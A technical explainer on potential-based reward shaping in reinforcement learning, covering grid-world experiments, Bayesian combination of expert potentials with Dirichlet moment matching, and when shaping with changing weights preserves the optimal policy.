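The agent sees only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells and has no memory. It learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a deep-learning method that adjusts the policy directly in small steps and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate values. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran 160 training runs, 10 for each condition, of 3 million steps each, and preregistered their main comparisons and statistical tests.

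Both main potentials are −1 at the start and rise to 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other uses the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. A third condition uses the straight-line potential with an added penalty next to lava. In a fourth, the agent receives a bonus whenever the straight-line potential rises but loses nothing when it falls, so the shaping is not potential-based.

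The results for LavaCrossing with the 7-by-7 view are below. The learning-curve area is the average success rate over all of training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise it. The early death rate is the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

| Condition | Learning-curve area | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
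| No shaping | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 | 0.225 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 | 0.533 |
| Straight-line with lava penalty | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1 of 10 | 0.563 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 | 0.289 |
| Bonus without a matching loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.077 |

The shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one (p = 0.014 after correction for multiple comparisons). The evidence that it beat no shaping was borderline with this view (p = 0.0499) but stronger with the 5-by-5 view, where the areas were 0.79 and 0.44 (p = 0.007). The difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping could easily be due to chance.

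Unshaped agents failed mainly because they could not find the opening in the lava. In a subset of the runs, they never got across in 88% of their timeouts. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, whereas the straight-line potential can rise even as the agent approaches the lava away from the opening.

The rule that terminal states have zero potential helps explain the early deaths. Lava is terminal, so entering it raises the potential from a negative number to zero. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over an episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted shaping total of 1, so only the task reward differs between them and lava is never the best choice. But an agent that has not yet learned what follows each step can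 still find lava attractive. With the smaller view, the early death rates were 0.187 without shaping, 0.430 with the shortest-path potential and 0.582 with the straight-line potential.

The bonus without a matching loss failed in all 20 runs, 10 on each task. An agent could earn a discounted total of about 2 by stepping back and forth between two cells, more than the reward for reaching the goal, and the trained agents looped in nearly every episode. These agents received the same distance information as those with the straight-line potential, so the form of the shaping reward caused the failure.

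Shaping had little room to improve learning on SimpleCrossing, because unshaped agents already reached an area of 0.89 with the larger view and 0.94 with the smaller one. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential clearly slowed learning, reducing the area to 0.82 (p = 0.002). With the shortest-path potential, 7 of 10 runs learned the task well, but the other 3 never learned it and timed out in almost every episode.

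Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a small payment that comes with every step. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The bracket measures progress, and the last term is positive when the potential is negative, even if the agent does not move. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still at the start receives 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over 324 steps without discounting. A successful 20-step episode collects only about 0.1 from this term. Discounting removes nearly all of the advantage of standing still, as the theorem requires, but PPO learns from shorter stretches of experience and from rescaled rewards. In the failed runs, the undiscounted total reward was higher for timing out (2.51 to 2.77) than for reaching the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

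To test the explanation, they added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the bonus into a small penalty. Two of 10 runs still never learned, so the bonus cannot be the only cause. The critic may have been unable to learn the shaped values from such a small view, or the rescaling may have distorted the shaping rewards. They tested neither possibility. The experiments also cover only two small tasks and one configuration of PPO.

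The same per-step term affects any potential that changes gradually. Müller and Kudenko point out that when a potential is positive, a small enough improvement earns a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, the potential has to rise by more than about 0.5 in one step for the shaping reward to be positive. They avoid this by using potentials that grow exponentially, so that each step of progress multiplies the potential by more than 1/γ.

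### Other results with neural networks

Potential-based shaping has had mixed results in other deep-learning tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in learning speed on a humanoid robot, although the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to changes of scale than ordinary shaping rewards. In a grid task from *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, potential-based shaping made one learner slightly unstable and left it with a worse policy. A second learner collapsed to a policy that was safe but earned no reward.

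In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's own current value estimate, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, so no expert is needed. They tested this with deep Q-learning on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting. It improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and made it worse in 6. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit because they use the best of six non-zero values of η for each game, chosen after seeing the results.

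Adamczyk and colleagues prove that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For the discount factor of 0.99 used in the Atari experiments, the upper limit is about 0.005. The best overall setting was around 2, about 400 times that limit, so the proof does not cover the results. Learning in a small grid was also fastest beyond the proven range, with about 20% fewer steps.

The agent's own estimate contains no outside knowledge, so it is not obvious why shaping with it should help. Adamczyk and colleagues show that no fixed potential would produce the same updates, so the method does more than improve the starting values. They prove that, for the simplest value-learning rule, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. With η = 2, the learning rate triples and the rewards shrink to a third. Their deep Q-learning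 agents use a more complicated update, but at least part of the gain may come from larger steps, which a designer could get without shaping.

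## How does Bayesian model combination set the weights?

Bayesian model combination sets the weights by comparing each expert's forecasts with the returns the agent observes. An expert's weight rises when the observed return was more probable under its forecast than under the current mixture of all forecasts, and falls when it was less probable. The exact calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, so Gimelfarb and colleagues use an approximation that stores one number per expert.

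### Averaging and combination

Bayesian model averaging, an older technique, also weights several models, but it assumes that exactly one of them is correct. Each weight is the probability that its model is the correct one, given the data so far. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls this "soft model selection". Several models share the weight only while there is too little data to tell them apart, and with more data nearly all the weight moves to one model.

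Suppose two experts forecast returns, and the first is closer in six out of every ten cases because it is accurate in more of the states. The closer forecast always gives the observed return a probability density of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.2. Model averaging multiplies each expert's densities over the whole record. After 100 returns, the first expert has 60 factors of 0.8 and 40 of 0.2, while the second has the reverse. The odds in favor of the first are 4²⁰ to 1, about a trillion to one. The second expert has practically no weight, although its forecast was closer for 40 of the 100 returns.

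In model combination, the unknown quantity is the mixture itself. If w is the first expert's weight, the mixture gives a density of 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w to a return that the first expert forecast better, and 0.8 − 0.6w to any other. The density of all 100 returns is

(0.2 + 0.6w)⁶⁰ (0.8 − 0.6w)⁴⁰,

which is largest at w = 2/3. With more data in the same proportions, the agent becomes surer that the weights should be two-thirds and one-third. If the first expert were closer in at least eight cases out of ten, the best mixture would give it all the weight, so model combination can still end with a single expert when the data favor one.

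Minka's example is a classification problem with three overlapping circles, each a hypothesis about the class. A point belongs to the class if it lies inside at least two of them. An equal vote among the three classifies every point correctly, but model averaging moves its weight to a single circle and becomes less accurate as the training set grows. Even if two hypotheses had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, averaging would eventually put all the weight on the second. To fix this, Minka applies the same Bayesian calculation to a larger set of hypotheses, made up of linear combinations of the original ones.

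In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011) tested this remedy on 50 classification data sets. They point out that under a standard error model, a classifier with 95% accuracy on 100 examples gets 17 times the weight of one with 94%. They trained ten decision trees, gave each a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, and weighted each of the 59,049 possible combinations by its probability given the data. The average accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 81.6% for model averaging and 82.4% for a single tree. Boosting, a non-Bayesian method that concentrates on the examples earlier models got wrong, reached 83.6%, so most of the gain came from simply combining models.

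Statisticians also use Bayesian stacking, which chooses the weights by how well the mixture predicts held-out data. In *Bayesian Aggregation*, Yao (2019) compares stacking with model averaging and considers combining predictions more stable than selecting one model. Gimelfarb and colleagues chose model combination because they expect it to converge to the best mixture instead of the best single expert, and to give estimates with lower variance. They cite Minka for the second reason, but Minka's note does not discuss variance.

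### What each expert forecasts

To compare an expert with the data, the agent needs a probability for each possible return, and a potential supplies only one number per state. Gimelfarb and colleagues treat that number as the center of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If expert i is right, the return from state s has mean Φᵢ(s) and variance σ². The evidence for the expert from an observed return d is the height of its curve at d:

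eᵢ = (1 / √(2πσ²)) exp( −(d − Φᵢ(s))² / 2σ² ).

The weights depend only on the ratios between the experts' evidence, so the factor in front of the exponential cancels. In the corridor, a return of 0.90 from B matches the perfect expert's forecast and is 1.80 away from the forecast of that expert's mirror image. With σ = 1, the evidence for the perfect expert is about 5 times the evidence for the mirror image. With σ = 0.5, it is about 650 times as large, so the choice of variance largely determines how fast the weights change.

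The normal curve comes from *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998), which keeps a probability distribution for every Q-value instead of a single estimate. Dearden and colleagues justify the normal curve by the central limit theorem, which states that sums of many random amounts tend towards a normal distribution. A return is such a sum if the discount factor is close to 1 and the task keeps moving among its states. Neither condition holds in the corridor, where a return contains at most one non-zero reward. They also treat the returns from different states as independent, which they concede is probably false because a state's value depends on the values of the states that follow it.

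Ideally, each expert would have its own variance for every state and action, but a large task would have too many variances to estimate. Gimelfarb and colleagues instead use a single variance throughout, the sample variance of the returns observed so far. They adapt this shortcut from Downey and Sanner's *Temporal Difference Bayesian Model Averaging* (2010), and their derivation closely follows that paper's. Downey and Sanner used model averaging to blend two estimates of the same return, one that relied more on the rewards the agent went on to collect and one that relied on its current Q-value for the next step. The two estimates shared a separate variance for each state and action.

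Pooling the returns from all states makes the evidence less able to distinguish between experts. An agent that always walks straight down the corridor observes returns of 0.81 from A, 0.90 from B and 1.00 from C. The return from each cell never varies, but the pooled standard deviation is about 0.08. With that value, the evidence for a perfect expert is only 1.2 times the evidence for one whose values are 0.05 too high everywhere. Separate variances for each cell would be close to zero and would rule out the second expert almost at once. Since such small errors hardly affect learning, the weaker evidence from pooling may be preferable.

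### A distribution over the weights

The experts' weights w₁ to w_N are at least zero and add up to one. In the model, each return comes from one expert's bell curve, and wᵢ is the probability that it is expert i's. The density of an observed return under a given set of weights is therefore Σ wᵢeᵢ, and the expected return from state s is

Φ̂(s) = Σ E[wᵢ] Φᵢ(s),

where E[wᵢ] is the expected weight of expert i. This is the combined potential that the agent uses for shaping. Since the data select weights that explain individual returns, these need not be the weights that bring the combined potential closest to V*.

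In every state, the combined potential lies between the experts' lowest and highest ratings. A conference reviewer of Gimelfarb and colleagues' paper asked whether the method therefore assumes that some weighted average of the experts equals the true value function. Shaping does not require this, but the combined potential cannot equal the true value function otherwise. For example, if every expert rates cell C below 0.8, no weights can produce its true value of 1.

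Before training, the agent has a prior distribution π(w) over the possible weights. Bayes' theorem multiplies it by the density of the new return:

new π(w) ∝ (Σ eᵢwᵢ) π(w).

The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive count αᵢ for each expert and a density proportional to the product of the terms wᵢ^(αᵢ − 1). The expected weight of expert i is αᵢ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the counts. For the same expected weights, a larger total concentrates the distribution more tightly around them. With two experts, counts of (1, 1) and (10, 10) both give an expected weight of 0.5, but the standard deviation of w₁ is 0.29 with (1, 1), where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and 0.11 with (10, 10).

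If the agent could see which expert's curve had produced a return, it would just add 1 to that expert's count. It sees only the return, so it has to keep every possibility. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by eᵢwᵢ raises the power of wᵢ by one, which gives a Dirichlet with one more count for expert i. The sum over the experts therefore turns one Dirichlet into a mixture of N of them. The probability of the component in which expert i gets the extra count is

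pᵢ = eᵢαᵢ / Σ eⱼαⱼ.

The next return splits each component again. *Method of Moments in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Duan, 2021) describes the number of components as doubling with each observation when there are two experts. Many components have the same counts and can be merged, which leaves 201 distinct components after 200 returns, a number a computer can handle. But with five experts, there are about 70 million after 200 returns, the length of a single episode in Gimelfarb and colleagues' grid experiments.

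### Replacing the mixture with one Dirichlet

After each return, the agent in Gimelfarb and colleagues' method replaces the mixture with a single Dirichlet that has the same expected value for every weight and the same expected square (second moment) for one of them. The next return splits this Dirichlet into N components, which the agent again replaces with one, so the amount of calculation per return doesn't grow.

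Both quantities follow from the standard formulas for a Dirichlet. Every component has a total count of α₀ + 1. Expert i's count is αᵢ + 1 in the component where it gets the extra count, which has probability pᵢ, and αᵢ in all the others. Its new expected weight is therefore

mᵢ′ = (αᵢ + pᵢ) / (α₀ + 1).

The second moment of wᵢ in a Dirichlet with counts α is αᵢ(αᵢ + 1) / (α₀(α₀ + 1)). Averaging this over the components gives

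sᵢ = (αᵢ + 1)(αᵢ + 2pᵢ) / ((α₀ + 1)(α₀ + 2)).

It remains to find a Dirichlet with these moments. Its expected weights fix the proportions between the counts but not their total. The second moment of one expert k supplies the total:

α₀′ = (mₖ′ − sₖ) / (sₖ − mₖ′²).

Each new count is then αᵢ′ = mᵢ′α₀′.

If two experts have counts (1, 1) and evidence (0.8, 0.2), the components have probabilities p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2. The first expert's new expected weight is (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6, and its second moment is 2 × 2.6/(3 × 4) = 0.433. The new total count is (0.6 − 0.433)/(0.433 − 0.36) = 2.27, so the new counts are about (1.36, 0.91).

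The exact density of w₁ after this update is a straight line, rising from 0.4 at w₁ = 0 to 1.6 at w₁ = 1. The Dirichlet that replaces it has the same mean and variance, but its density is zero at w₁ = 0 and grows without limit as w₁ approaches 1. This difference has little effect on the weights. If the same evidence arrives a second time, the expected weight is still exact, at 0.679, because with two experts it depends only on the mean and variance, which the Dirichlet matches. An error first appears at the third return, where the approximation gives 0.738 instead of 0.736.

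With more than two experts, a single Dirichlet usually cannot match every second moment, so the total of the new counts depends on which expert's second moment is used. Suppose three experts have counts of 1 each and evidence of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The new expected weights are 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 in every case, but the total is 3.30 using the first expert's second moment and 3.49 using the second's. In their experiments, Gimelfarb and colleagues used the expert whose weight had the largest variance. The formula for the total divides by this variance, so a very small variance could cause numerical errors.

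### How far one return moves a weight

The formula for the new expected weight becomes easier to read when it shows the change from the old one. Write mᵢ = αᵢ/α₀ for expert i's current expected weight and ē = Σ mⱼeⱼ for the average evidence under those weights. Then pᵢ = mᵢeᵢ/ē, and subtracting mᵢ from mᵢ′ gives

mᵢ′ − mᵢ = mᵢ(eᵢ/ē − 1) / (α₀ + 1).

In the worked example, ē is 0.5, so the first expert's weight rises by 0.5 × (1.6 − 1)/3 = 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6.

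An expert's weight rises if their evidence is above the weighted average and falls if it is below. The weights reflect only how the experts compare with one another, so when every expert's evidence is the same, the counts don't change, even if all the forecasts were badly wrong.

The change is also proportional to the expert's current weight, so an expert that has lost nearly all its weight recovers slowly. For example, if an expert has a weight of 0.01 when the total count is 50, a return for which that expert's evidence is three times the average raises its weight by only 0.0004.

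Each step is divided by α₀ + 1, so the steps shrink as the total count grows. The starting counts determine how large the steps are at first. With five experts and a starting count of 1 for each, the first return can raise a weight by at most 0.8/6, or about 0.13. With starting counts of 100, the limit is 0.8/501, or about 0.0016. Gimelfarb and colleagues allow any positive starting counts. A designer can use large counts to keep a few lucky returns from shifting the weights much, or unequal counts to favor an expert with a good record.

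The total count can fall after a return, whereas it would always rise by 1 if the agent could see which expert had produced the return. Suppose the counts are (9, 1) and a return gives evidence of (0.1, 0.9), which favors the second expert even though the first has most of the weight. Both components then have a probability of 0.5. The first expert's expected weight drops from 0.9 to 9.5/11 = 0.864, its second moment is 10 × 10/(11 × 12) = 0.758, and the total falls from 10 to about 9.06. The new counts are about (7.82, 1.24). The agent is now less certain about the weights, so the next return can move them slightly further. If the evidence had been (0.9, 0.1), the total would have risen to about 10.84.

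Duan proved that, in a simple case, this kind of update makes a component's expected weight converge with probability 1 to its true proportion in the mixture, even though each step discards some information. In this case, there are two components and two possible observations, the probability of each observation under each component is known, and the observations are independent draws from a fixed mixture. The proof also assumes that the counts stay above some positive limit. The opening example, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, fits this case if the two kinds of return arrive independently at random, so the first expert's expected weight would converge to 2/3.

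Returns in reinforcement learning are not independent draws from a fixed mixture. The agent's policy improves during training, so later returns from the same state tend to be higher, and returns from the same episode share many rewards. Gimelfarb and colleagues leave convergence analysis to future work.

### The complete algorithm

The first of the two procedures updates the counts after one return.

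```
UPDATE-COUNTS(α, e)
    α₀ ← sum of all αᵢ
    for each expert i:
        pᵢ ← eᵢαᵢ / (sum of all eⱼαⱼ)
        mᵢ ← (αᵢ + pᵢ) / (α₀ + 1)
        sᵢ ← (αᵢ + 1)(αᵢ + 2pᵢ) / ((α₀ + 1)(α₀ + 2))
    k ← the expert with the largest sᵢ − mᵢ²
    total ← (mₖ − sₖ) / (sₖ − mₖ²)
    for each expert i:
        αᵢ ← mᵢ × total
    return α
```

The second procedure trains the agent and calls the first.

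```
TRAIN-WITH-EXPERTS(Φ₁, ..., Φ_N)
    choose positive starting counts α
    for each episode:
        Φ̂(s) ← (sum of all αᵢΦᵢ(s)) / (sum of all αᵢ)
        F(s, a, s′) ← γΦ̂(s′) − Φ̂(s)
        train for one episode on the reward R + F,
            recording each state and the return from it
        for each recorded state s and return d:
            update the sample variance σ² with d
            for each expert i:
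                eᵢ ← normal density at d, mean Φᵢ(s), variance σ²
            α ← UPDATE-COUNTS(α, e)
```

Gimelfarb and colleagues note that the agent could update the weights after every step instead of between episodes, but this would require extra care to keep the optimal policy the same.

The computation per return grows in proportion to the number of experts. With five experts and an episode of 200 steps, the agent computes 1,000 densities and updates five counts 200 times. It stores only the counts and a few running totals for the variance, and can discard each return after use. Gimelfarb and colleagues conclude that the method increases the running time of the underlying learner by at most a constant factor. This assumes that the potentials are quick to evaluate. If an expert is a large neural network, evaluating it in every state the agent visits could take longer than the rest of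 the training.

An implementation also has to avoid dividing by zero. If a return lies 40 standard deviations from every forecast, each density is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent, and all the evidence rounds to zero. Since only the ratios matter, the program can work with logarithms and subtract the largest from each before converting them back.

The weights are the same in every state. In the opening example, the first expert might have been closer in six returns out of ten because each expert knew a different part of the task. The agent would still give them weights of two-thirds and one-third, even in states where the second expert is better. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest an extension that lets the weights depend on the state, which would require more memory.

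The agent also doesn't choose actions to find out which expert is right. In Gimelfarb and colleagues' algorithm, the distribution over the weights affects the agent's actions only through the combined potential. Dearden and colleagues, by contrast, kept distributions over Q-values so that their agent could try the actions it had most to learn from. The conference reviewer who asked Gimelfarb and colleagues about the true value function also criticized the lack of such exploration, because an agent could choose actions that test the experts.

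### What the approximation gives up

Another reviewer objected that the Dirichlet Gimelfarb and colleagues get by matching the mean and second moment is not the closest one in the usual sense. Statisticians often measure the distance from an exact distribution to an approximation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the exact density and the approximate one. The Dirichlet that minimizes this divergence matches the exact distribution's expected logarithm of every weight, E[log wᵢ].

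The objection is correct, and Gimelfarb and colleagues acknowledge it in the published paper. They explain that matching the logarithms has no closed-form solution, so the agent would have to solve for the counts by repeated approximation after every return. They consider this too slow for learning during training.

Besides being faster, matching the mean gives more accurate expected weights. In the worked example, the Dirichlet with the smallest KL divergence has counts of about (1.34, 0.92), which give the first expert an expected weight of 0.594. The exact value is 0.600, which matching the mean preserves. The combined potential depends only on the expected weights, so it makes sense to get these right and accept a slightly worse fit elsewhere. Minimizing the KL divergence would be better if the agent used the whole distribution, for instance to judge how much it could learn by testing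 an expert.

Later updates still contain some error even when the approximation matches the mean. The spread of the distribution affects how far the next return moves the weights, and with three or more experts the approximation gets part of that spread wrong. Gimelfarb and colleagues do not compare the approximate weights with exact ones, although the exact calculation would be feasible for two experts.

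### Which return feeds the evidence

The paper is ambiguous about what the agent should compare with the forecasts. Gimelfarb and colleagues define R_t as the temporal-difference target, which is the next reward plus γ times the agent's current estimate of what follows. They then use the same symbol for the returns that update the weights. If these are Monte Carlo returns, each is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent actually received until the end of the episode.

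The difference is large early in training. Suppose an agent with no shaping and all Q-values at zero walks straight down the corridor from A. The temporal-difference targets are 0, 0 and 1, because the estimates for the cells ahead are still zero. The Monte Carlo returns are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. Suppose also that one expert is perfect and another forecasts zero everywhere, with starting counts of (1, 1) and σ fixed at 0.5. After this trip, the perfect expert's expected weight is 0.75 if the agent uses Monte Carlo returns. It is only 0.44 if the agent uses temporal-difference targets, because two of the three targets are zero, as the other expert forecast.

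Shaping adds a further problem that training does not fix. An agent that learns from shaped rewards has Q-values that are lower by Φ̂(s) in each state than if it learned from task rewards alone. If the combined potential equals V*, the best shaped Q-value in every state is zero. The target for moving from B to C, computed from the task reward and these Q-values, is then 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, even after the agent has learned the task perfectly. The expert that correctly forecast 0.90 would keep losing weight to the one that forecast zero. Adding γΦ̂(s′) to the target would correct this, but the paper's pseudocode does not include that step. A Monte Carlo return avoids the problem if it sums only task rewards.

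Dearden and colleagues describe a related risk. In one version of their method, the agent treated the expected value of the future return as an observation when updating its distributions. It quickly became too confident and could settle on a poor policy. A more cautious version allowed for uncertainty about the future return but required numerical integration. With their better rule for choosing actions, the cautious version collected an average reward of 1,100 in the second half of a maze experiment, compared with 660 for the first version. With their other rule, the cautious version did worse, collecting 122 compared with 176.

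The released code resolves the ambiguity in favor of Monte Carlo returns. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee refer to "the Monte Carlo estimate for updating the posterior over experts" in the notes to the paper's software package, *Bayesian Reward Shaping Ensemble Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They also report fixing a critical error in an earlier version, which computed this estimate in the wrong order.

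The order matters because a program normally computes Monte Carlo returns backwards from the end of the episode. In the corridor, it starts with 1 for C, multiplies by 0.9 to get 0.90 for B, and again to get 0.81 for A. If it assigned these returns to the states in the opposite order, it would record 1 for A and 0.81 for C, and would favor an expert that rated A highest and C lowest. It is unclear from the notes which mistake the earlier version made or whether it affected the weights published in 2018.

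## Does the optimal policy survive when the weights change during training?

The optimal policy stays the same if the weights change only between episodes, as they do in Gimelfarb and colleagues' algorithm. It can also stay the same if they change within an episode, but only if the agent computes the shaping rewards in a particular way. Neither result guarantees that the agent will find the optimal policy. That depends partly on whether the weights ever settle, which nobody has proved.

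### Changing the weights between episodes

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping with a single fixed potential does not change the optimal policy. Gimelfarb and colleagues argue that shaping with their combined potential cannot change the "asymptotically optimal policy" either, since it is also a potential. Their argument needs one more step, because the combined potential changes after every episode.

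The combined potential Φ̂ₖ is fixed within episode k. If it is zero at the last state, the discounted shaping rewards in that episode add up to −Φ̂ₖ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total differs from one episode to the next, but the agent's actions within an episode don't affect it. The fixed-potential theorem therefore applies to each episode separately, so the optimal policies in every episode are the same as in the original task.

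In the chain with γ = 0.9, suppose the perfect expert gives potentials of 9 for A and 10 for B, and the bad expert gives 5 for A and −4 for B. The perfect expert has a weight of 0.75 in one episode and 0.9 in a later one, and the bad expert has the remaining weight. The combined potential is then 8 for A and 6.5 for B in the first episode, and 8.6 for both in the later one.

| State and action | Q* with shaping, first episode | Q* with shaping, later episode |
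|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| A, forward | 1 | 0.4 |
| B, back | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| B, forward | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Going forward is better by 0.9 in A and by 1.9 in B, both times.

What the agent does in one episode affects the weights in the next, which creates a possible loophole. In an episode that starts in A, the agent's shaping rewards total −9 if the perfect expert has all the weight, but −5 if the bad expert has it. An agent that added up its rewards over many episodes could therefore gain by acting in ways that shift weight to the bad expert. Q-learning and SARSA don't create this incentive, because they count rewards only until the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues reach the same condition for exploration bonuses, which a designer can safely refresh during training as long as nothing changes within an episode.

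### Changing the weights within an episode

A designer might want faster updates if episodes are very long, or if the task never ends. For a safe way to do this, Gimelfarb and colleagues refer to *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012). Devlin and Kudenko let the potential depend on time as well as on the state. If the agent arrives in state s at time t and in the next state s′ at time t′, the shaping reward is

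F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

For a single expert whose weight changes from wₖ to wₖ₊₁ during the step, this becomes

γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s).

A simpler method is to compute the ordinary shaping reward and multiply it by the current weight, which gives wₖ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. Bahrpeyma found that methods which fade shaping out on a schedule do something like this, and that none of those in the review used the paired form. The chain shows why the difference matters. Suppose the bad expert is the only one, with a weight of 1 on the first step and 0.5 from then on.

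| Path | Move | Rescaled shaping reward | Paired shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A to B | −8.6 | −6.8 |
| Direct | B to goal | 2 | 2 |
| Direct | Discounted total | −6.8 | −5 |
| Detour | Wait in A | −0.5 | −2.75 |
| Detour | A to B | −4.3 | −4.3 |
| Detour | B to goal | 2 | 2 |
| Detour | Discounted total | −2.75 | −5 |

The task returns are 9 for the direct path and 8.1 for the detour. With rescaling, the totals become 2.2 and 5.35, so the agent gets a higher total by wasting a step on the detour. With pairing, the totals are 4 and 3.1, and the direct path keeps its lead of 0.9.

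Rescaling fails because the agent enters its second state while the weight is 1 and leaves it when the weight is 0.5, so half of that state's potential never cancels. If the agent is in A when the weight drops, the leftover is 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25. If it is in B, the leftover is −1.8. The agent therefore gains 4.05 by being in A instead of B, which is more than the 0.9 it loses by waiting.

A much smaller drop would have the same effect, because the detour wins whenever the weight falls by more than 1/9, or about 0.11. Suppose the bad expert shares the weight with an expert that rates every state at zero, and both start with a count of 1. A single return can then cause a fall of that size if its evidence favors the other expert by more than five to one.

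With pairing, the agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses the same amount on departure, even if the weights have changed in between. Devlin and Kudenko use this to show that the shaped return of any sequence of states is the task return minus Φ(s₀, t₀), the potential of the first state at the start. A program can follow the rule by storing the combined potential it computed when the agent arrived and subtracting it on the next step instead of computing it again.

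The cancellation works even if the agent's behavior changes the weights. Suppose waiting in A drops the bad expert's weight to 0.2 instead of 0.5. Waiting now earns −4.1, moving to B earns −1.72, and reaching the goal earns 0.8. The discounted sum is again −5.

Devlin and Kudenko's proof assumes sequences that never end, so it doesn't cover tasks with episodes, as Lidayan and colleagues point out. In such tasks, the potential of the last state remains in the sum and can depend on the agent's actions. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the effect eventually becomes negligible if the potential is bounded and only rises during training. That result doesn't apply to a combination of experts, because the combined potential rises and falls as experts gain and lose weight. The usual remedy, setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, does work. In tasks that never end, the potential has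 to stay within fixed limits throughout training, which the combined potential does if the experts' own ratings are bounded.

### Potentials that depend on the learner's own data

Bahrpeyma warns against overinterpreting this theorem when the potential depends on what the learner has experienced. If the potential depends only on time, the designer can add time to the state, and the usual theory applies to the enlarged task. The same works if the potential depends on a summary of experience, such as visit counts, as long as the next summary depends only on the current one and on what happens next. But if the potential depends on the agent's Q-values, replay buffer or current policy, the enlarged state must include the learner itself. A result about that enlarged process does not establish that the original task's optimal policy remains optimal.

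The cancellation still holds along every path, but the agent's table has only one entry for a move whose correct shaped value depends on the weights. Going forward from A is worth 4 if the bad expert has a weight of 1 and 6.5 if it has a weight of 0.5. The proofs that Q-learning converges assume a single correct value for each move.

Gimelfarb and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem within an episode because its weights stay fixed. A version that updated after every step would probably have it. A Monte Carlo return is available only when the episode ends, so the agent would have to compare the experts with the temporal-difference target, which contains its own Q-values. There is some reason for caution, since a guarantee published in 2015 for potentials learned from advice turned out to be false.

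### What happens to values the agent has already learned

If the weights change only between episodes, the agent still starts the new episode with its old Q-values. Suppose two actions in a state have true values of 5 and 4, the state's combined potential is 0, and the agent has learned both values correctly. A change in the weights then raises that potential to 3 and leaves those of other states the same. The correct shaped values are now 2 and 1, but the agent corrects only the value of the action it takes. Once it has lowered the first value to 2, the second is still 4, so the worse action looks better by 2. When the agent tries that action again, its value falls towards 1 and the correct order returns.

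With a learning rate of 0.5 and no random exploration, the agent recovers quickly. It takes the better action, then the worse one, then the better one twice, then the worse one once more, and the better one from then on.

A falling potential can do more harm. Suppose the potential drops from 3 back to 0, so that the learned values of 2 and 1 should become 5 and 4. If the agent explores the worse action first, its value rises from 1 to 2.5 and overtakes the better action's outdated value of 2. The agent then prefers the worse action, whose value climbs towards 4, while the better action's value stays at 2 until the agent tries it at random.

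Devlin and Kudenko describe this kind of reordering in their proof that shaping with a changing potential is not equivalent to any choice of starting Q-values. For a single agent, they expect the reordering to be temporary and to affect exploration but not the final policy, if the usual conditions for convergence hold, including that the agent keeps trying every action.

Wiewiora's equivalence for fixed potentials shows exactly how a change of weights affects a tabular agent. During an episode, the sum of the shaped agent's Q-values and the current combined potential changes just as an unshaped agent's Q-values would. When the weights change between episodes, the Q-values stay the same but the potential changes, so the sum changes by the same amount. The shaped agent therefore learns like an unshaped agent that adds each state's change in potential to all its Q-values in that state between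 episodes.

Subtracting the change in potential from the shaped agent's Q-values would prevent the reordering. In the first example, this would immediately turn 5 and 4 into 2 and 1. But new weights influence the agent only through their mismatch with its old values, which the subtraction would remove. The sums would stay the same, so the agent would behave as if it had kept its initial weights, and learning about the experts would have no effect on its behavior.

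### Shaping rewards in the replay buffer

A replay buffer has the same problem with rewards. If the learner stores the shaped reward with each step, that reward becomes outdated when the weights change. In Gimelfarb and colleagues' deep Q-learning experiment on the grid, the buffer held 10,000 steps and episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so a full buffer covered at least 50 episodes and about as many versions of the potential. They do not specify whether the learner kept the old shaping rewards or recomputed them.

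Stale rewards do little damage if the agent makes every move equally often under every version of the potential. The stored shaping rewards then average out to those of the average potential, which is itself a potential. But a learning agent gives up some moves early and discovers others late. Suppose the buffer holds moves out of A from a time when the bad expert had all the weight, and moves out of B from a later time when the perfect expert had it. This mixture of shaping rewards made waiting forever the best policy in an earlier example, so an agent that trained on this buffer for long enough would learn to wait. If the weights have stopped changing, the effect fades as new steps replace the old ones.

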